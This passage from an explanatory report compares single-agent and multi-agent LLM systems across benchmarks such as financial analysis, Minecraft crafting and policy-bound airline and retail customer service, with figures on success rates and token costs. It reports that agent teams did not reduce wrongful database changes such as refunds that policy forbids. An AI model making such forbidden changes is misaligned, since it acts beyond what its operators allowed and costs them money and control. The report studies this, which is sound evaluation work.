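When Tran and Kiela also replaced 30 per cent of the context's tokens with random ones, the single agent stayed ahead, but at 70 per cent the sequential design was clearly better. The single agent also stayed ahead when they added irrelevant sentences, which is closer to what a search engine might do. So a pipeline may help when the context is badly corrupted, though few builders would want to rely on such material.

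### Tasks where a team helped, and tasks where it hurt

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison, in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. (This is a different Kim from the one whose team measured correlated errors.) The study tested 260 combinations of nine models, five designs (one single-agent and four team) and six kinds of task. The design with a central coordinator is the most relevant here because the coordinator checks the other agents' work before combining it.

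| Task | Single agent | Team with a central coordinator |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% |
| Research across many web pages | 31.8% | 31.9% |
| Common office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | 50.6% |
| Tasks at a computer's command line | 34.4% | 27.8% |
| Planning how to craft items in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% |

The financial tasks divide naturally. One agent can study regulatory news while another reads company filings and a third assesses operations, without waiting for each other. Crafting an item in Minecraft, however, is a short sequence in which each move depends on the last. The team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check the inventory, although the agent doing the crafting could already do both. All four team designs scored 39 to 70 per cent lower than the single agent on this task.

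On average, the teams' effect was close to zero. Designs in which agents checked one another's work made 22.7 per cent fewer factual errors on average than a single agent, so central checking had some value. But it did not lead to more completed tasks overall, as the centrally coordinated team succeeded on 46.3 per cent of tasks and the single agent on 46.6 per cent.

The team also took about 28 turns per task, compared with 7 for the single agent. Kim and colleagues say they matched total reasoning tokens, but they also report that the coordinated team had almost the same success rate as the single agent and about a third as many successes per thousand tokens. The teams must therefore have used more tokens of some kind, so the comparison may slightly favor them.

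As a rule of thumb, Kim and colleagues suggest that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45 per cent of the time, but the effect behind this threshold is no longer statistically significant when they account for having only six benchmarks. Later work still points mostly the same way. *PACE* (2026), which reviews comparisons at equal budgets, cites one with 23 models in which debate often did no better than a simple majority vote.

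*AgentRadio* (2026) is a strong counterexample. Its agents track one another's progress while collaborating on long tasks. Four agents running Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 62.1 per cent of the tasks at $19.45 per task, while the best of six independent attempts by a single agent succeeded on 37.9 per cent at $17.76. With a DeepSeek model, coordination added 19.4 percentage points at about equal spending. Extra computation can't explain gains that large. But a single agent running the newer Opus 4.8 reached 57.2 per cent, so a better model could provide much of the same benefit without a team.

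### A team that has to follow a policy

Most of these tasks have no customer and no rules about what the agent may do. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested a setting much closer to a refund pipeline. Their agents handled simulated airline, retail and telecom customers under a written policy. One agent planned and spoke to the customer, another read and changed the database, and a third advised on the policy. They compared this team with a single agent running the same model, and limited the tokens each system could write in a conversation.

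The team's success rate was on average 28 percentage points lower than the single agent's, with a plausible range of 12 to 44 points. The team did worse in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and task that passed the basic checks, and tied in the other. Without the limit, the team at best matched the single agent, while using 5.5 times the tokens. The limit applied only to what the agents wrote, not to the prompts the team read repeatedly.

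The most important result for oversight is that the team did not measurably reduce wrongful changes to the database, such as refunds that the policy forbids. The team often failed instead by running out of tokens or doing nothing.

Yang and Shi disclose a serious flaw in their team of agents, however. The planning agent never saw the exact specifications of the database tools, and the database agent failed to carry out about three-quarters of the planning agent's orders for changes exactly as written. Yang and Shi built a fix but didn't repeat the main experiment with it, so a better team might have lost by less. The policy adviser also couldn't stop any orders. Yang and Shi describe a version that could veto them, but they didn't evaluate it. The experiment is therefore good evidence against adding an adviser of this kind, but little evidence about a gate that can block orders.

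Kang and colleagues found more favourable results for checkers. When they added one to an agent on the same airline tasks, the share of tasks the agent completed in all four attempts rose by 6 to 12 percentage points. The study didn't give the agent the same amount of computation with and without the checker, but it added a specific check on the agent's work instead of dividing the whole job among agents.

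### Which stages do the work?

The most direct way to see whether a stage helps is to test the system with and without it. Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* with a planner, an executor that acts and a critic that comments when progress stalls. All three used the same small model (7 billion parameters). The experimenters tuned the instructions automatically, allowing the same number of model calls for the team as for the executor alone.

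The team succeeded on 76.9 per cent of 134 simulated household tasks and the tuned executor alone on 75.4 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The team needed 32.2 calls per task, compared with 18.0 for the executor. Dylan and colleagues examined each role's contribution and traced the whole improvement over an untuned agent to the executor. On a shopping task, the team scored lower than the executor, but that difference could also be due to chance.

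This is weak evidence about critics in general, because a critic that shares the executor's weights will tend to miss the same errors. A larger model might also make better use of separate roles. But many cheap pipelines use one model for every role, and for those a single agent with several sets of instructions may be enough. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) found that such an agent performed nearly as well as a team, with far fewer tokens and less delay, until it had so many similar skills that it began to confuse them.

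Removing a single control from VeriWeave, the rule-based policy program, often had a much larger effect, although only on synthetic cases that closely matched that control. Each control applied a rule that no other part of the program did, whereas Dylan and colleagues' critic was another pass by the same model over the same task.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) makes a similar distinction, treating separate agents as easiest to justify when they differ in permissions, models, sensors, owners or verifiable expertise. By that test, there is good reason to keep a refund pipeline's payment password in a separate program and to have its judge check the bank record independently, but much less reason to have one model plan, reason, criticise and reflect in four separate calls.
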